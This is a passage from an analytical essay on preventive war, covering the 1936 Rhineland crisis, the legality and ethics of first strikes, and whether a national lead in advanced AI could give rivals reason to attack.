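Stephen Van Evera, whom Tingley quotes, argued that cooperation failed partly because many Europeans expected a war or a peaceful shift in power to settle the control of Europe soon, so they saw only a short future in which they could benefit from cooperation. In Tingley's experiment, however, the students with the short future fought less. The cases differ because the short game probably left nothing to divide after the decisive moment, while control of Europe would have continued to matter for decades.

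### When governments act on the motive

Levy argued in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) that the strength of the preventive motive depends on how fast a state expects to decline, how far behind it expects to end up, how likely it thinks a later war is, and its chances of winning. His later article adds the conditions under which a government would have to fight today.

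A good chance of an easy victory is probably the most important of these conditions, and Levy thinks this condition explains why weak states rarely start preventive wars against rivals that are pulling further ahead. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is the main exception. Dale Copeland argues that Japanese leaders expected trade restrictions to cut them off from badly needed resources, and chose a desperate war as the lesser evil.

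Levy suggests a psychological reason for choices like this one. People tend to take greater risks when all of their options look like losses, and they discount future losses less heavily than future gains. A leader facing decline may therefore accept worse odds than the model allows for.

A state can wait more safely if it finds a strong ally or buys weapons from one, so it has less need to fight before its rival grows. After the Czech sale, Israel tried and failed to get weapons from France and the United States, which strengthened its reasons for war. Copeland's work suggests that when there are several great powers, allies are easier to find and a state that exhausts itself in a preventive war has more to fear from third parties. He therefore expects preventive wars to be more common when two states dominate. The Cold War doesn't fit this argument well, since two states dominated it and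 neither attacked the other. Nuclear weapons may be the reason, but if so, the number of great powers mattered less than how destructive a war would be.

The evidence on democracies is mixed. Randall Schweller argued that democracies do not fight preventive wars, especially against states of comparable strength. Levy thinks this goes too far, although he finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant than other states to fight them. Voters may think it wrong to attack first, and elected leaders are more likely than dictators to lose office after losing a war. The strategist Bernard Brodie thought that Americans would support really bold action only out of great anger or great fright, and that a rival's new weapons would not frighten them enough. But American attitudes to preventive war have changed, and democracies have fought preventive wars, as Israel did in 1956 and the United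 States did in 2003.

Beliefs about the rival's aims matter more in practice than they do in Fearon's model, where the rising side always uses whatever leverage it has. Governments fear a rising state more if they already have a territorial dispute or a long rivalry with it, because they expect it to use its new strength against them. They also ask how long that strength will last. Levy thinks the declining side is more likely to attack if it expects the power shift to be permanent. In his view, Britain's policy towards Germany in the mid-1930s rested on the belief that Germany's advantage would be temporary.

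## Whether France and Britain missed a chance in 1936

On 7 March 1936 Adolf Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that borders France and Belgium. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles had banned German forces and fortifications west of the Rhine and in a strip 50 kilometres wide to its east. Germany had accepted the ban again in the 1925 Treaty of Locarno, with Britain and Italy as guarantors.

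The ban left western Germany open to a French army. According to *The First Capitulation* (Parker, 2011), ending it moved the line Germany could defend, and the areas where it could gather an army to attack in the west, forward by about a hundred miles. This was a large and sudden shift in power, and the declining side had plenty of warning. France and Britain did not fight, and a far worse war began three and a half years later.

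### From the march to the British refusal

Watt (1956), in *The Reoccupation of the Rhineland*, follows the crisis day by day. Hitler made his decision on 12 February, when France had a caretaker government and France and Britain were both at odds with Italy over its invasion of Abyssinia. His excuse was that France's new pact with the Soviet Union was incompatible with the Locarno Treaty. On the day of the march, he also offered his neighbours 25-year non-aggression pacts and hinted that Germany might return to the League of Nations.

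Estimates of the German force differ because they count different things. *The British Perception of the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936* (Huang 1973) cites a German letter for a total of 19 battalions and 30 artillery units. *Appeasement Reconsidered* (Record 2005) mentions only the three battalions that crossed to the west bank of the Rhine. The archive German History in Documents and Images puts the number of soldiers at about 30,000, while Watt's figure of about 35,000 includes armed police. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1955), the force grew to about 100,000 within a few weeks because the army absorbed the state police and several paramilitary groups. French intelligence reported 265,000 at the time because it counted the members of every Nazi party organisation in the region.

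The French cabinet met that morning. Georges Mandel, its strongest personality, demanded immediate mobilisation, but the heads of the armed services discouraged this. General Maurice Gamelin, who led the army, asked for a partial mobilisation of about 750,000 men. The navy and air force said they could not act without a general mobilisation, which ministers thought would be economically disastrous. Three days later Gamelin was prepared to consider marching into the Saarland, a small region on the French border. He would ask Belgium to let his troops through to the Rhineland plain only if the Germans resisted. The foreign ministry insisted on backing from the League or the other Locarno powers for any such move, so that France would not look like the aggressor. The cabinet never reached a decision.

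Pierre-Étienne Flandin, the French foreign minister, took his case to the British. He wanted an ultimatum demanding that Germany withdraw, and no negotiations until it did. By Flandin's account, the prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, replied that Britain was in no state to go to war and could not accept any policy that risked one. British newspapers of the left and right opposed action, and Lord Lothian told Flandin that the Germans were only going into "their own back garden". France eventually obtained a promise of talks between the two countries' military staffs, in which Britain could offer only two divisions within 15 days of the outbreak of war.

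The political scientist Scott Silverstone blames the inaction mainly on Britain. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), he describes the French as willing to drive the Germans back over the Rhine if Britain gave at least political support, which it refused. Watt's account supports only part of this. The French civilians demanded action but did not insist on it, the generals always found reasons to delay, and the appeal to the League let the cabinet put off a choice that would have split it. The army had no plan for a quick advance, though ministers had pressed it since January to study one. A British promise of support might have forced the French to decide, but their army would still not have been ready to march that week.

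### What has to be true for a chance to have been missed

The usual argument has four premises: Germany was still weak, force would have made it withdraw, withdrawal would have toppled or tamed Hitler, and no worse war would have followed. Even if each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 percent.

Germany's weakness is the easiest part of the missed-chance argument to defend. Germany had 35,000 soldiers and police in the Rhineland and had brought back conscription only a year earlier, while France could call up 750,000 men with a partial mobilisation. But France had no good means of exploiting that weakness quickly, because it had organised its army to hold the Maginot Line, the chain of forts it had been building since 1929, and to mobilise slowly for a long war. The war minister, Louis Maurin, said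 it would be mad to spend billions on the forts and then advance in front of them.

The French also overestimated German strength, though it is hard to tell how much the generals believed the figure of 265,000 rather than just finding it convenient. In Fearon's account, hidden information makes war more likely because each side may overrate its own chances. In 1936 it probably made war less likely, because France underrated its chances and gave way.

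Accounts differ on whether German troops would have withdrawn if the French had acted. Watt writes that they were to do so, and EBSCO's *German Troops March into the Rhineland* attributes the order to the war minister, Werner von Blomberg. The documents that prosecutors produced at the Nuremberg trials do not settle the matter. Blomberg's order of 2 March, in the trial transcript on the history site PHDN, describes a "surprise move" to garrisons in the zone, and the part that the prosecutors read out does not mention retreat. Some historians have concluded from other German plans that the forward troops would have fought while falling back to the Rhine. Germany would then still have held the eastern part of the zone, and the two armies would already have been fighting.

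Much of the evidence for an easy French victory comes from what Germans said later, and they had their own reasons for saying it. Langworth, in *Churchill and the Rhineland*, reports that Hitler called the 48 hours after the march the tensest of his life. His interpreter, Paul Schmidt, remembered him adding that a French advance would have forced a humiliating retreat, but Hitler was telling a story about his own daring. At Nuremberg, General Alfred Jodl said that the French covering army could have blown the Germans to pieces, but generals on trial had reason to suggest that they had known better than Hitler and that the Allies could have stopped him. Hermann Göring, who despised the generals' caution, told his interrogators that the army had no orders to withdraw. Hitler's public statements at the time are no more reliable. The History Place quotes his vow of 7 March to "yield to no force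 whatever", but he would have said this whether or not he was bluffing.

The German leaders' conduct in March 1936 is better evidence. Hitler lost his nerve on 5 March and talked of postponing or cancelling the operation, though even this story depends partly on his adjutant, Friedrich Hossbach, who claimed to have calmed him. The following week, German attachés in London telegraphed that the chances of war and peace were about even. Blomberg then wanted to pull the garrisons out of Aachen, Trier and Saarbrücken, but Hitler ignored him. Hitler held firm against that warning, but nobody knows how he would have responded to a French advance. An advance would probably have recovered part of the zone, but it is much less certain that it would have recovered all of it without serious fighting, especially since Gamelin was thinking of beginning with the Saarland.

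The weakest premise is that a retreat would have brought Hitler down or changed him. General Heinz Guderian said after the war that Hitler would have fallen, and a failed gamble would certainly have strengthened the officers who had warned against it. But there was no organised military plot to remove Hitler in March 1936, and a foreign invasion might have rallied Germans behind him.

Hitler had also backed down before and survived. In July 1934 Austrian Nazis murdered their country's chancellor, Italy moved troops to the border, and Hitler disowned the plotters. He annexed Austria less than four years later. In May 1938, when foreign newspapers reported that Czechoslovak and Western firmness had made him call off an attack, he was furious and ordered his generals to prepare to destroy Czechoslovakia that autumn. These cases suggest that a setback in the Rhineland would have delayed him,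 perhaps long enough to matter, but give little reason to expect that it would have made him peaceful.

The British feared above all that using force would start another great war. Silverstone says the documents show this clearly, and he thinks the fear was reasonable. His "preventive war paradox" is that an attacker often wins the battle but creates the danger it meant to avoid, because the victim wants revenge. Across 2,500 years he found only two exceptions, Rome's destruction of Carthage and Israel's strike on Syria in 2007. His count probably exaggerates the effect, since states usually launch preventive attacks on rivals they already expect to fight, so some of the later violence would have happened anyway. But France's experience partly supports him. When it sent troops into the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, in 1923 to enforce reparations, it antagonised both Germany and Britain,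 and it withdrew its last troops in August 1925.

Still, a war in 1936 should be compared with the one that began in 1939. In 1936 Germany had no fortifications in the west and no pact with the Soviet Union, and Czechoslovakia still had its army and border defences. A war that year might have been long and terrible, but it is hard to imagine one as destructive as the Second World War. It was therefore plausible to predict that force would cause a war, but not that it would cause a worse one.

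### Why leaders who saw the danger waited

In *The Preventive War That Never Happened* (2007), Norrin Ripsman and Jack Levy argue that British and French leaders recognized the threat, but that the British thought the military balance had already moved against them, especially in the air, and expected rearmament to improve it by the end of the decade. French leaders were more inclined to act but would not do so without Britain.

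If that was what the British believed, then under the theory of preventive war they had no reason to fight in 1936. Suppose that B's chance of winning is 0.3 today but will be 0.5 once it has rearmed, and that war again destroys a fifth of the prize. Fighting now is worth 0.24 a year to B, while fighting later would be worth 0.40. B should wait, making concessions in the meantime if it has to. Levy summarized preventive thinking as "better now than later", but the British had concluded that fighting later would be better.

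Rearmament did repair some of the weakness. By 1940 Britain had the radar and modern fighters it had lacked in 1936, and it survived the German air attack that summer. The British forecast was roughly right about the air war but badly wrong about the land war, in which the alliance needed the French army to hold and France fell in six weeks.

Waiting was also dangerous because a side with a temporary lead has a reason to attack before it loses that lead. Hitler saw Germany's position this way. According to Hossbach's record of a meeting in November 1937, he told his commanders that Germany had to act by 1943–45 at the latest because its relative strength would decline after that. The British also expected time to favour them and France in the end, but they took this as a reason for patience.

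The French position is harder to fit into the model. Watt calls the demilitarised zone France's one remaining guarantee from its victory in 1918. Once Germany had fortified the zone, France could not expect to get it back, so the loss was permanent or nearly so. The German foreign minister, Konstantin von Neurath, told an American diplomat that Germany would do nothing active abroad until it had "digested" the Rhineland. He said that once the fortifications were up, the countries of central Europe would realise that France could no longer enter Germany at will.

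But France mainly lost the ability to invade Germany, and its generals seem to have given up on the Rhineland in 1929. The loss probably looked larger to France's eastern European allies, who relied on a French attack to draw German troops away, than to the officers who would have had to carry it out. France also hoped to replace the demilitarized zone with a firm British alliance, as a declining state can make up for lost power by finding a partner. Flandin's demands make sense as an attempt to get that alliance, even if he doubted that anyone would march.

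Money limited the French too. *France and the Remilitarization of the Rhineland, 1936* (Schuker, 1986) challenged the conventional view that France had the power to act and lacked only the will. It stressed that the treasury was short of cash and the franc was under pressure, so mobilising might have set off a financial crisis. It also stressed that the army had no force able to strike at once. This is a stronger explanation than cowardice, and it agrees with what ministers told each other on 7 March. It does not fully excuse the French, because although the treasury's weakness was a matter of months, their governments had spent many years building an army for defence while promising to protect allies on the far side of Germany.

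### The Polish proposal of 1933

If leaders did miss a chance in 1936, acting earlier should have been easier, since Germany had barely begun to rearm when Hitler took office in January 1933. Rockoff (2025) tells the popular version of an earlier attempt in a student newspaper article, *Józef Piłsudski*. In this version, the Polish leader sent a secret envoy to Paris in February 1933 to propose a preventive war, and the French refused.

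Historians disagree about whether Piłsudski, Poland's leader, proposed a preventive war against Germany to France in 1933. *The Polish Blitz, More than a Mere Footnote to History* (2009) argues that he did prepare for war and that Western appeasement doomed the plan. *How the Polish Leader Blackmailed the German Fuhrer* (2026), a hostile account in a Russian journal, treats the threat as a way of extracting a deal from Hitler. Poland certainly reinforced its small garrison in the harbour of Danzig in March 1933. The evidence for an offer to France is much thinner and comes largely from rumours and later recollections. The historian Zygmunt Gasiorowski examined it in 1955 and was not convinced that Piłsudski had ever made one.

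A threat of war could have been useful to Poland even if Piłsudski never meant to carry it out. Germany signed a non-aggression pact with Poland in January 1934, when Poland still had the stronger army. Hitler renounced the pact in April 1939 and invaded that September. Germany kept the agreement until it was strong enough to gain by breaking it, as one would expect in a commitment problem.

By 1936 Poland was no longer pressing for action, if it ever had been. Its foreign minister, Józef Beck, assured France that Poland would honour its engagements, but he was confident that France would not act. He told a colleague that the German march did not trigger the alliance.

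### Hindsight and the threats that faded

Winston Churchill did more than anyone to establish the idea of a missed chance. In 1946 he said that no war in history had been easier to prevent, and in his memoirs he wrote that the Allies in March 1936 "had only to act to win". He was more careful at the time, urging a coordinated plan under the League and suggesting that the World Court decide whether the Franco-Soviet pact had voided Locarno. If Germany won the case, he wrote, the League could not seriously challenge what it had done. The historian Robert Rhodes James, whom Langworth quotes, charged that Churchill said nothing about the Rhineland because he was hoping for a cabinet post. Langworth shows that this is too harsh, but he cites no call by Churchill for Britain to use force. Silverstone finds in New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* (2016) that nobody of stature in Britain wanted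 to back France in a preventive war.

Churchill may have been sincere. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical episode ended rate that ending as more likely than people who don't know it do, even when they are asked to ignore what they know. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

Hindsight can have a large effect on judgments about preventive war. Suppose, for illustration, that a great war would mean a loss of 100, that using force in 1936 has a 20 percent chance of starting one at once, and that otherwise it halves the chance of one later. A government that sees a 30 percent chance of a later war expects to lose 30 by waiting and 32 by acting, so it waits. Anyone who treats the later war as certain because it happened will put the loss at 100 from waiting and 60 from acting, and will conclude that the government should have acted. The two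 disagree even though they make the same assumptions about what force could achieve. The break-even point is a one-in-three chance of a later war, and a reasonable person in March 1936 could have estimated the chance as higher or lower than that.

*Reflecting on the Rhineland Crisis* (RealClearHistory, 2026) notes that Horace Rumbold, Britain's ambassador in Berlin, warned in April 1933 that Hitler intended to carry out what he had written in *Mein Kampf*. So the future was not entirely unforeseeable, although Silverstone sometimes implies that it was. Silverstone cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts' long-range political forecasts were about as accurate as chance. Tetlock's later work found people who forecast much better, but mostly over about a year, and a preventive war has to be justified by what will happen several years ahead. A government in 1936 would also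 have had to know that Rumbold was the adviser to believe.

The same essay places the turning point in March 1939 instead. When Germany occupied Prague, it could no longer claim to be uniting Germans or correcting the injustices of Versailles. By waiting, Britain had learned what it needed to know, but in the meantime Germany had fortified its western border and taken over Czechoslovakia's weapons. A successful preventive war, however, removes much of the evidence that it was necessary. Henry Kissinger, who regarded the Rhineland as a real turning point, acknowledged that if the democracies had confronted Hitler early, historians would still be arguing about whether he was a misunderstood nationalist or a maniac.

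Selective memory makes the problem worse, because people remember missed chances that were followed by disaster and forget most of the feared threats that faded. In April 1950 the American strategy paper NSC-68 warned that within four years the Soviet Union might be able to launch a surprise atomic attack that could decide a war. No attack came, and few people now say the United States missed its chance to strike in 1950. Silverstone adds the 1994 crisis with North Korea, where the verdict on whether a chance was missed still depends on what North Korea does with its weapons. Someone who wants to learn from the 1930s when to strike would have to compare the Rhineland with all of these cases, including the ones in which the rising power turned out to be tolerable.

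### Suez and Iraq

Anthony Eden was Britain's foreign secretary during the Rhineland crisis and its prime minister when Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956. Henderson, in *Hitler and the Rhineland, 1936*, writes that Eden had the earlier crisis in mind during the later one. Britain and France invaded Egypt that autumn and had to withdraw under American pressure. Nasser kept the canal and did not become another Hitler. Eden had learned to act early, but he could not tell from the comparison whether Nasser was the same kind of opponent. According to Henderson, Margaret Thatcher also had 1936 in mind when she decided to resist Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982. She was responding to an invasion that had already happened, so she did not need to predict one.

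Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, supporters of the war used the 1930s to argue that delay would be more dangerous than action. Record quotes Richard Perle, who chaired a Pentagon advisory board, comparing an attack on Saddam Hussein with a strike on Hitler at the time of the 1938 Munich agreement. Perle said that such a strike would have meant immediate war, but "Later was much worse." When an interviewer raised the evidence about Iraq's weapons, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, replied that countries had once said the same about Hitler, and that millions had died. This argument reverses the burden of proof, because doubts about the evidence then resemble the complacency of the 1930s.

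Record's main objection is that threats on Hitler's scale are rare. Most aggressive states want something limited and will sacrifice only so much to get it. Iraq in 2003 had also been through 12 years of war and sanctions. He also argues that Hitler could be neither appeased nor deterred, and that war was inevitable while he stayed in power. If so, the case for fighting him early was stronger than for fighting almost anyone since, which makes 1936 a poor guide to other rivals. Record does not think this settles whether the United States should have invaded Iraq, since he saw a strong moral and legal case for removing Saddam that did not depend on the comparison with Hitler.

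## When law and ethics allow a first strike

People who compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler were claiming that a first strike could be right as well as prudent. The theory of preventive war is only about prudence. In the running example, B does better by attacking A this year, but that doesn't show that the attack is right.

A hard case arises when B is certain that in two years A will be able to dictate terms to it forever, but A is peaceful, has never threatened B, and has no plan to attack anyone. May B start a war today, while it could still win?

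Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, traces most objections to preventive war to uncertainty. In the example, B is certain of what A will be able to do, which removes much of that uncertainty and shows which objections remain. But A may never do what it becomes able to do, and B cannot be certain that it will.

### From the Caroline to the UN Charter

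The traditional legal test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a small steamer. In 1837 it carried supplies from the American side of the Niagara River to rebels against British rule in Canada, who held Navy Island in the river. British militia crossed to the American shore, seized the ship and set it adrift above Niagara Falls.

In 1841 Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that to justify its 1837 raid on the American steamer *Caroline*, Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it. *The Merits of the Case* quotes a later historian who thought the raid hardly met it. It also quotes the English lawyer Robert Phillimore, who defended the raid in 1842, arguing that the rebels had been firing on the British frontier day and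 night. So lawyers took their test for using force before an attack from a case in which the shooting had already started.

B fails Webster's test easily, since two years leave plenty of time for deliberation.

The UN Charter is stricter still on its face. It bans the use and threat of force between states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and only until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Lawyers disagree about whether a state has to wait until it is attacked. McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, notes that many of them read the article literally and conclude that even preemption is illegal. A high-level United Nations panel was more permissive in 2004, saying that a state may act against an imminent attack if nothing else would stop it and the response is proportionate. But McMahan and the panel agree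 that a state may not wage preventive war on its own authority.

If A later extracted concessions by threatening war, it would be breaking the UN Charter. But Article 51 permits self-defense if an armed attack occurs, and A might get the concessions without attacking. B might then have no clear legal right to respond with force.

### The American strategy of 2002

*Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, the chapter on weapons of mass destruction in the Bush administration's September 2002 National Security Strategy, acknowledged that lawyers had often required an imminent threat before a first strike, usually a visible mobilisation of armies, navies and air forces. The administration argued that terrorists and "rogue states" could hide their weapons and use them without warning, so the United States had to "adapt the concept of imminent threat". It would act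 "preemptively" even when it did not know where or when an attack would come.

Brookings (2002) pointed out in December that the Bush administration was stretching "preemption" to cover preventive war. McMahan thinks the word was useful because lawyers disagree about whether preemption is legal but agree that preventive war is illegal. He endorses the legal scholar Kimberly Kessler Ferzan's view that the administration was abandoning the requirement that a threat be imminent rather than adapting it. Vice President Dick Cheney came close to admitting this in October 2003, when he mocked critics who said that Iraq had posed no imminent threat by asking since when tyrants had politely announced their intentions.

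The administration had a fair point about evidence, since satellites can detect an army gathering at a border but may miss a bomb in a shipping container. It also worried that rogue states might use their weapons to blackmail the United States into tolerating their aggression against others. This is a fear of losing leverage, as in Fearon's reading of the Kuwait war. Redefining "imminent attack" cannot cover it, because a state whose blackmail succeeds has no need to attack the United States.

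As worded, the doctrine doesn't cover B's case, since A is not a rogue state or an enemy. But the administration also held that a larger threat strengthens the case for acting early, and few threats are larger than permanent subjection. McMahan sees a related inconsistency. The administration's main charges against Iraq were that it had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought an aggressive war and had made bellicose threats. He thinks all three were also true of the United States, but no American official would have accepted that Iraq could therefore attack first.

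### The UN panel's answer

In 2004, a UN panel reviewed collective security after the Iraq war had divided the Security Council. It opposed letting states decide for themselves to use preventive force, because "allowing one to so act is to allow all." It said a state with good arguments and evidence for preventive action should take them to the Council, which can authorise force against distant threats as well as near ones.

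The panel also wanted the Council to ask whether the threat was serious enough, whether stopping it was the real purpose, whether anything short of force would work, whether the planned force was the minimum necessary, and whether acting was likely to do more harm than not acting. B could argue that a permanent loss is serious, but it would have more trouble showing that nothing short of force would work, because A is peaceful and has two years to negotiate.

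The panel's claim about delay is the weak step in its answer. It argued that if the Council refuses, there will "by definition" be time for persuasion, negotiation and deterrence, and time to consider force again. That is reasonable if the danger is a distant attack. But B will lose the option of using force in two years, even if an attack would come much later or never.

The panel admitted that the Council's decisions had often been inconsistent and unpersuasive, and wanted to reform the Council from within. If A held one of the five permanent seats, it could veto any action against itself. Kaufman (2005), in *What's Wrong With Preventive War?*, would require the Council's authority unless the Council had failed completely. Such a veto might count as complete failure, but a government that has just lost a vote is a poor judge of that.

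### Imminence as the last chance to act

Suppose an illness will leave you paralysed for a time, starting in about a week. An old enemy tells you that he will kill you then, and you find the plan in his diary. The police don't believe you, and you can't go elsewhere because only one hospital can keep you alive. McMahan thinks most people would agree that you may kill him now, although his attack is not imminent. Courts, however, have refused to find justified self-defence when a woman killed her sleeping husband after he had repeatedly beaten her, even where they accepted that she reasonably feared for her life.

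Cases like these suggest measuring imminence by when the defender must act instead of when the attacker will strike. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, went some way towards this in his 2012 principles on self-defence against terrorists and other armed groups. He proposed judging imminence by all the circumstances, including how immediate and probable the attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks, how much harm it would do, and whether the defender is likely to get another chance to stop it with less harm to bystanders. A state could act without knowing exactly where the attack would come, provided it had an objective basis for expecting one.

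Critics objected that Bethlehem was replacing the practice of all states with the legal opinions of powerful ones. Lawyers have since extended the principles from armed groups to states. Some defenders of Israel's strikes on Iran argued that the threat was imminent because Iran would have used a nuclear warhead as soon as it had one.

In Bethlehem's version, a closing window is only one of several considerations, all of which concern an attack. B can point to the window and to the size of its loss, but not to any probability of an attack or history of violence. If the window alone were enough, the test would permit far too much, because every declining state has a last good moment to fight. France had one before Germany fortified the Rhineland, as did the United States before the Soviet Union built up its nuclear arsenal. The test would also favour early wars, because governments rarely know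 when their window will close.

An expected permanent shift is therefore harder to describe as an imminent threat than any other danger. The defender's last chance to stop a terrorist's bomb may come only days before the explosion, while the last chance to act before a permanent shift may come years before any attack. The attack may also never come, because the two sides may settle peacefully on terms that are worse for the declining side. In that case, the declining side would be claiming self-defence against a bad bargain.

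### Walzer's line

The political theorist Michael Walzer thought Webster's test too strict, because it lets a state do little more than respond to a blow it can already see coming. He would allow a first strike against a "sufficient threat", in which a rival has shown a clear intention to do harm, is preparing actively enough to make that intention dangerous, and waiting would greatly increase the risk. He thought the threat to Israel in June 1967 met these conditions. The White House also used the phrase "sufficient threat" in 2002, but did not adopt his conditions.

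Walzer argued that a change in the balance of power is not a sufficient threat to justify a first strike. He considered the old argument that the balance protects the freedom of states, and that a war to preserve it does less harm if fought early. He replied that power is always shifting, so a rule permitting war over each shift would produce one war after another.

Under Walzer's rule, B is not allowed to attack, because A intends no harm and is preparing none. But his argument that allowing preventive attacks would lead to endless wars is weaker here than in the cases he had in mind, since very few shifts let one state dictate to another forever. He also wanted to protect states' political independence, which B may be about to lose. One could keep his rule and add an exception for total, permanent shifts. But governments would claim the exception much too often, because leaders can badly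 overestimate a coming loss, as Kennedy apparently did with the Chinese bomb.

The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel, whom Walzer discusses, offered a compromise. When a neighbour is about to become much stronger and has already shown signs of injustice or ambition, a state may ask for guarantees, and may fight if the neighbour refuses. A has shown no such signs, and its refusal wouldn't reveal much, since even a peaceful state may be unable to offer a guarantee that would bind it later. B should still ask, because A would rather limit its future strength than fight, and so has good reason to look for a guarantee that works.

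### A licence that rivals would share

The philosopher David Luban argued in a 2004 article that the real value of the ban on preventive war lies in preventing wars, not in protecting state sovereignty. If the law let every state attack potential threats, two rivals would become threats to each other simply because each might use that permission. Each could then attack the other in self-defence.

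Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, explains how a settled rule against striking first makes waiting safer. A state that expects its rival to obey the rule has less reason to attack, and because the rival can see this, it has less reason to attack too. Suppose two equal rivals each get 0.50 of a prize worth 1 from peace, and a side that attacks first wins with probability 0.6. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, attacking first is worth 0.48, suffering a first attack is worth 0.32, and a simultaneous attack is worth 0.40 to each. Each side does better to wait if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is below 20 percent. A government that announces a policy of striking first may push its rival's estimate above that threshold.

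A general licence would also be bad for B. If everyone knew B was entitled to attack within two years, A would have to prepare for a war it had never wanted. Once B's forces began to gather, A could strike them first and would have the better claim under Webster's test.

Shue adds that the rule removes only one reason for war, the fear of being attacked if one waits. B doesn't have that fear, because it expects A to stay at peace. B worries that A will become overwhelmingly strong, and the rule doesn't protect it from that. So although Luban's argument gives the world good reason to deny B a licence to strike first, B may have no selfish reason to obey.

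Luban did accept preventive war in a narrower set of cases, against serious threats from rogue states. The abstract of Luban (2016), a Russian translation of the central sections of his article, rules out fighting to protect a state's interest in a higher standard of living, or to stop a threat whose gravity doesn't come from the target's deliberate acts. Both exclusions protect a rival that is merely growing richer. A deliberate project to gain dominance, such as the AI projects that some strategists would threaten with sabotage, is a harder case, though its builders would still have to resemble a rogue state for his exception to apply.

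### Penalties for those who prove wrong

Also in 2004, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed permitting some preventive force while holding governments accountable for it. A state would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to a review by an impartial body after any action. If the Council blocked action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures. The reviewers would check each side's claims and whether the force had been proportionate. They could find against the states that attacked or those that had opposed them, and sanctions would follow. Because Buchanan and Keohane wanted to protect everyone's human rights, a threat to one state's national security would not be enough to justify force.

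The scheme suits a case like Iraq in 2003, where the dispute was about weapons that investigators could look for once inside the country. The United States would probably have faced sanctions after the investigators reported.

It suits B much less well. Investigators might confirm that A had been growing stronger, but not that A would have abused its strength, because the war would have denied A the choice. The size of the penalty is also hard to set. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.95, attacking gains B only 0.16 of one year's yield if B could get the best possible terms in peace, so a modest fine would deter it. If A would set the terms, attacking gains B about four years' yield, and a modest fine would not be enough.

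Penalties for wrongly opposing action also depend on someone being able to impose them later. If B were refused permission to act and obeyed, and A then became permanently dominant, A could shield the governments that had sided with it.

### People who have not yet done wrong

On one explanation, imminence matters only because an attack that is under way or about to begin is good evidence that harm is coming. McMahan shows that this cannot support a sharp moral line between imminent and more distant threats, since an attacker may repent or collapse at the last moment, and a distant threat can be more certain than a near one.

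McMahan thinks the explanation also leaves out what the target has done to lose its protection against attack. He compares preventive war with punishment. Even if the only purpose of prison were to prevent future crimes, we could still insist on jailing only people who had already committed a crime. The law does punish some preparations, such as conspiracy, but it does so by making them crimes themselves. He concludes that preventive war can be just in principle, but very rarely in practice.

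By this standard, B may not attack. The enemy in the paralysis case had planned a murder and announced it. A's government has done nothing of the kind, and its soldiers and citizens have done even less. Luban answers such objections by pointing out that all wars, including just ones, harm innocent people. That is true, but a state that defends itself against an invasion is at least fighting the invaders, whereas in B's war the soldiers on the other side would be as innocent as the civilians.

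B might reply that preventing some terrible losses outweighs even killing innocent people. Whether B faces such a loss depends on the terms A would dictate. In the running example, B's share of a yearly revenue falls from 0.50 to 0.26, and it is hard to see how preventing that drop could justify thousands of deaths. If A meant to enslave B's people, the case for war would be far stronger, but A would then not be a peaceful rival, and evidence of its plans would count against it as the diary does against the would-be murderer. B might instead fear that A's present leaders are decent but some later ruler will not be. That fear may be reasonable because the shift in power is permanent, but it is a guess about people who may not have been born yet, and B's certainty about the balance of power does not support it.

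## Whether one state's lead in AI gives rivals reason to attack

Some people expect AI to put the United States or China in roughly B's position, facing a rival that will soon be able to dictate terms forever. Neither country can be as certain as B was that its rival will gain that power.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who want states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals whatever they did. A country that built a superintelligence would not have this advantage if its rivals could still deter it.

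### The argument for attacking

Supporters of an American race to superintelligence say that whoever builds it first will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States can't let China win. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that China can reason the same way about an American project, and may risk a war to stop it. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects the winners to have "complete dominance over those who don't" have superintelligence, and China and Russia can read such statements too. Katzke and Futerman call such an attack by China preemptive, but it would be preventive, since the United States would not be about to attack anyone.

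The argument that one state's lead in AI gives rivals reason to attack has five premises. The lead has to produce overwhelming power, and that power has to last. Rivals have to see this coming while they can still act, and an attack has to be able to stop it with losses they can bear. Finally, the leader has to be unable to make a believable promise of restraint.

If all five premises are true, B has a very strong reason to fight in the running example. Suppose that from next year A is certain to win a war and would lose nothing by fighting one. B can then keep only what A chooses to leave it, which may be nothing. Even if B received all of this year's yield, at a discount factor of 0.95 that would be worth only as much as 0.05 a year, while fighting today is worth 0.40. B would attack unless its discount factor were 0.60 or lower.

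To show what follows from the case for racing, Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. They don't argue that this assumption is true, but they say it requires a sudden leap in military capability and a way around nuclear deterrence.

### Why Fearon thinks nuclear deterrence will survive

Fearon, whose 1995 model is the basis for much of this argument, doubts that it fits AI. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that neither existing AI nor superintelligence is likely to help a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival.

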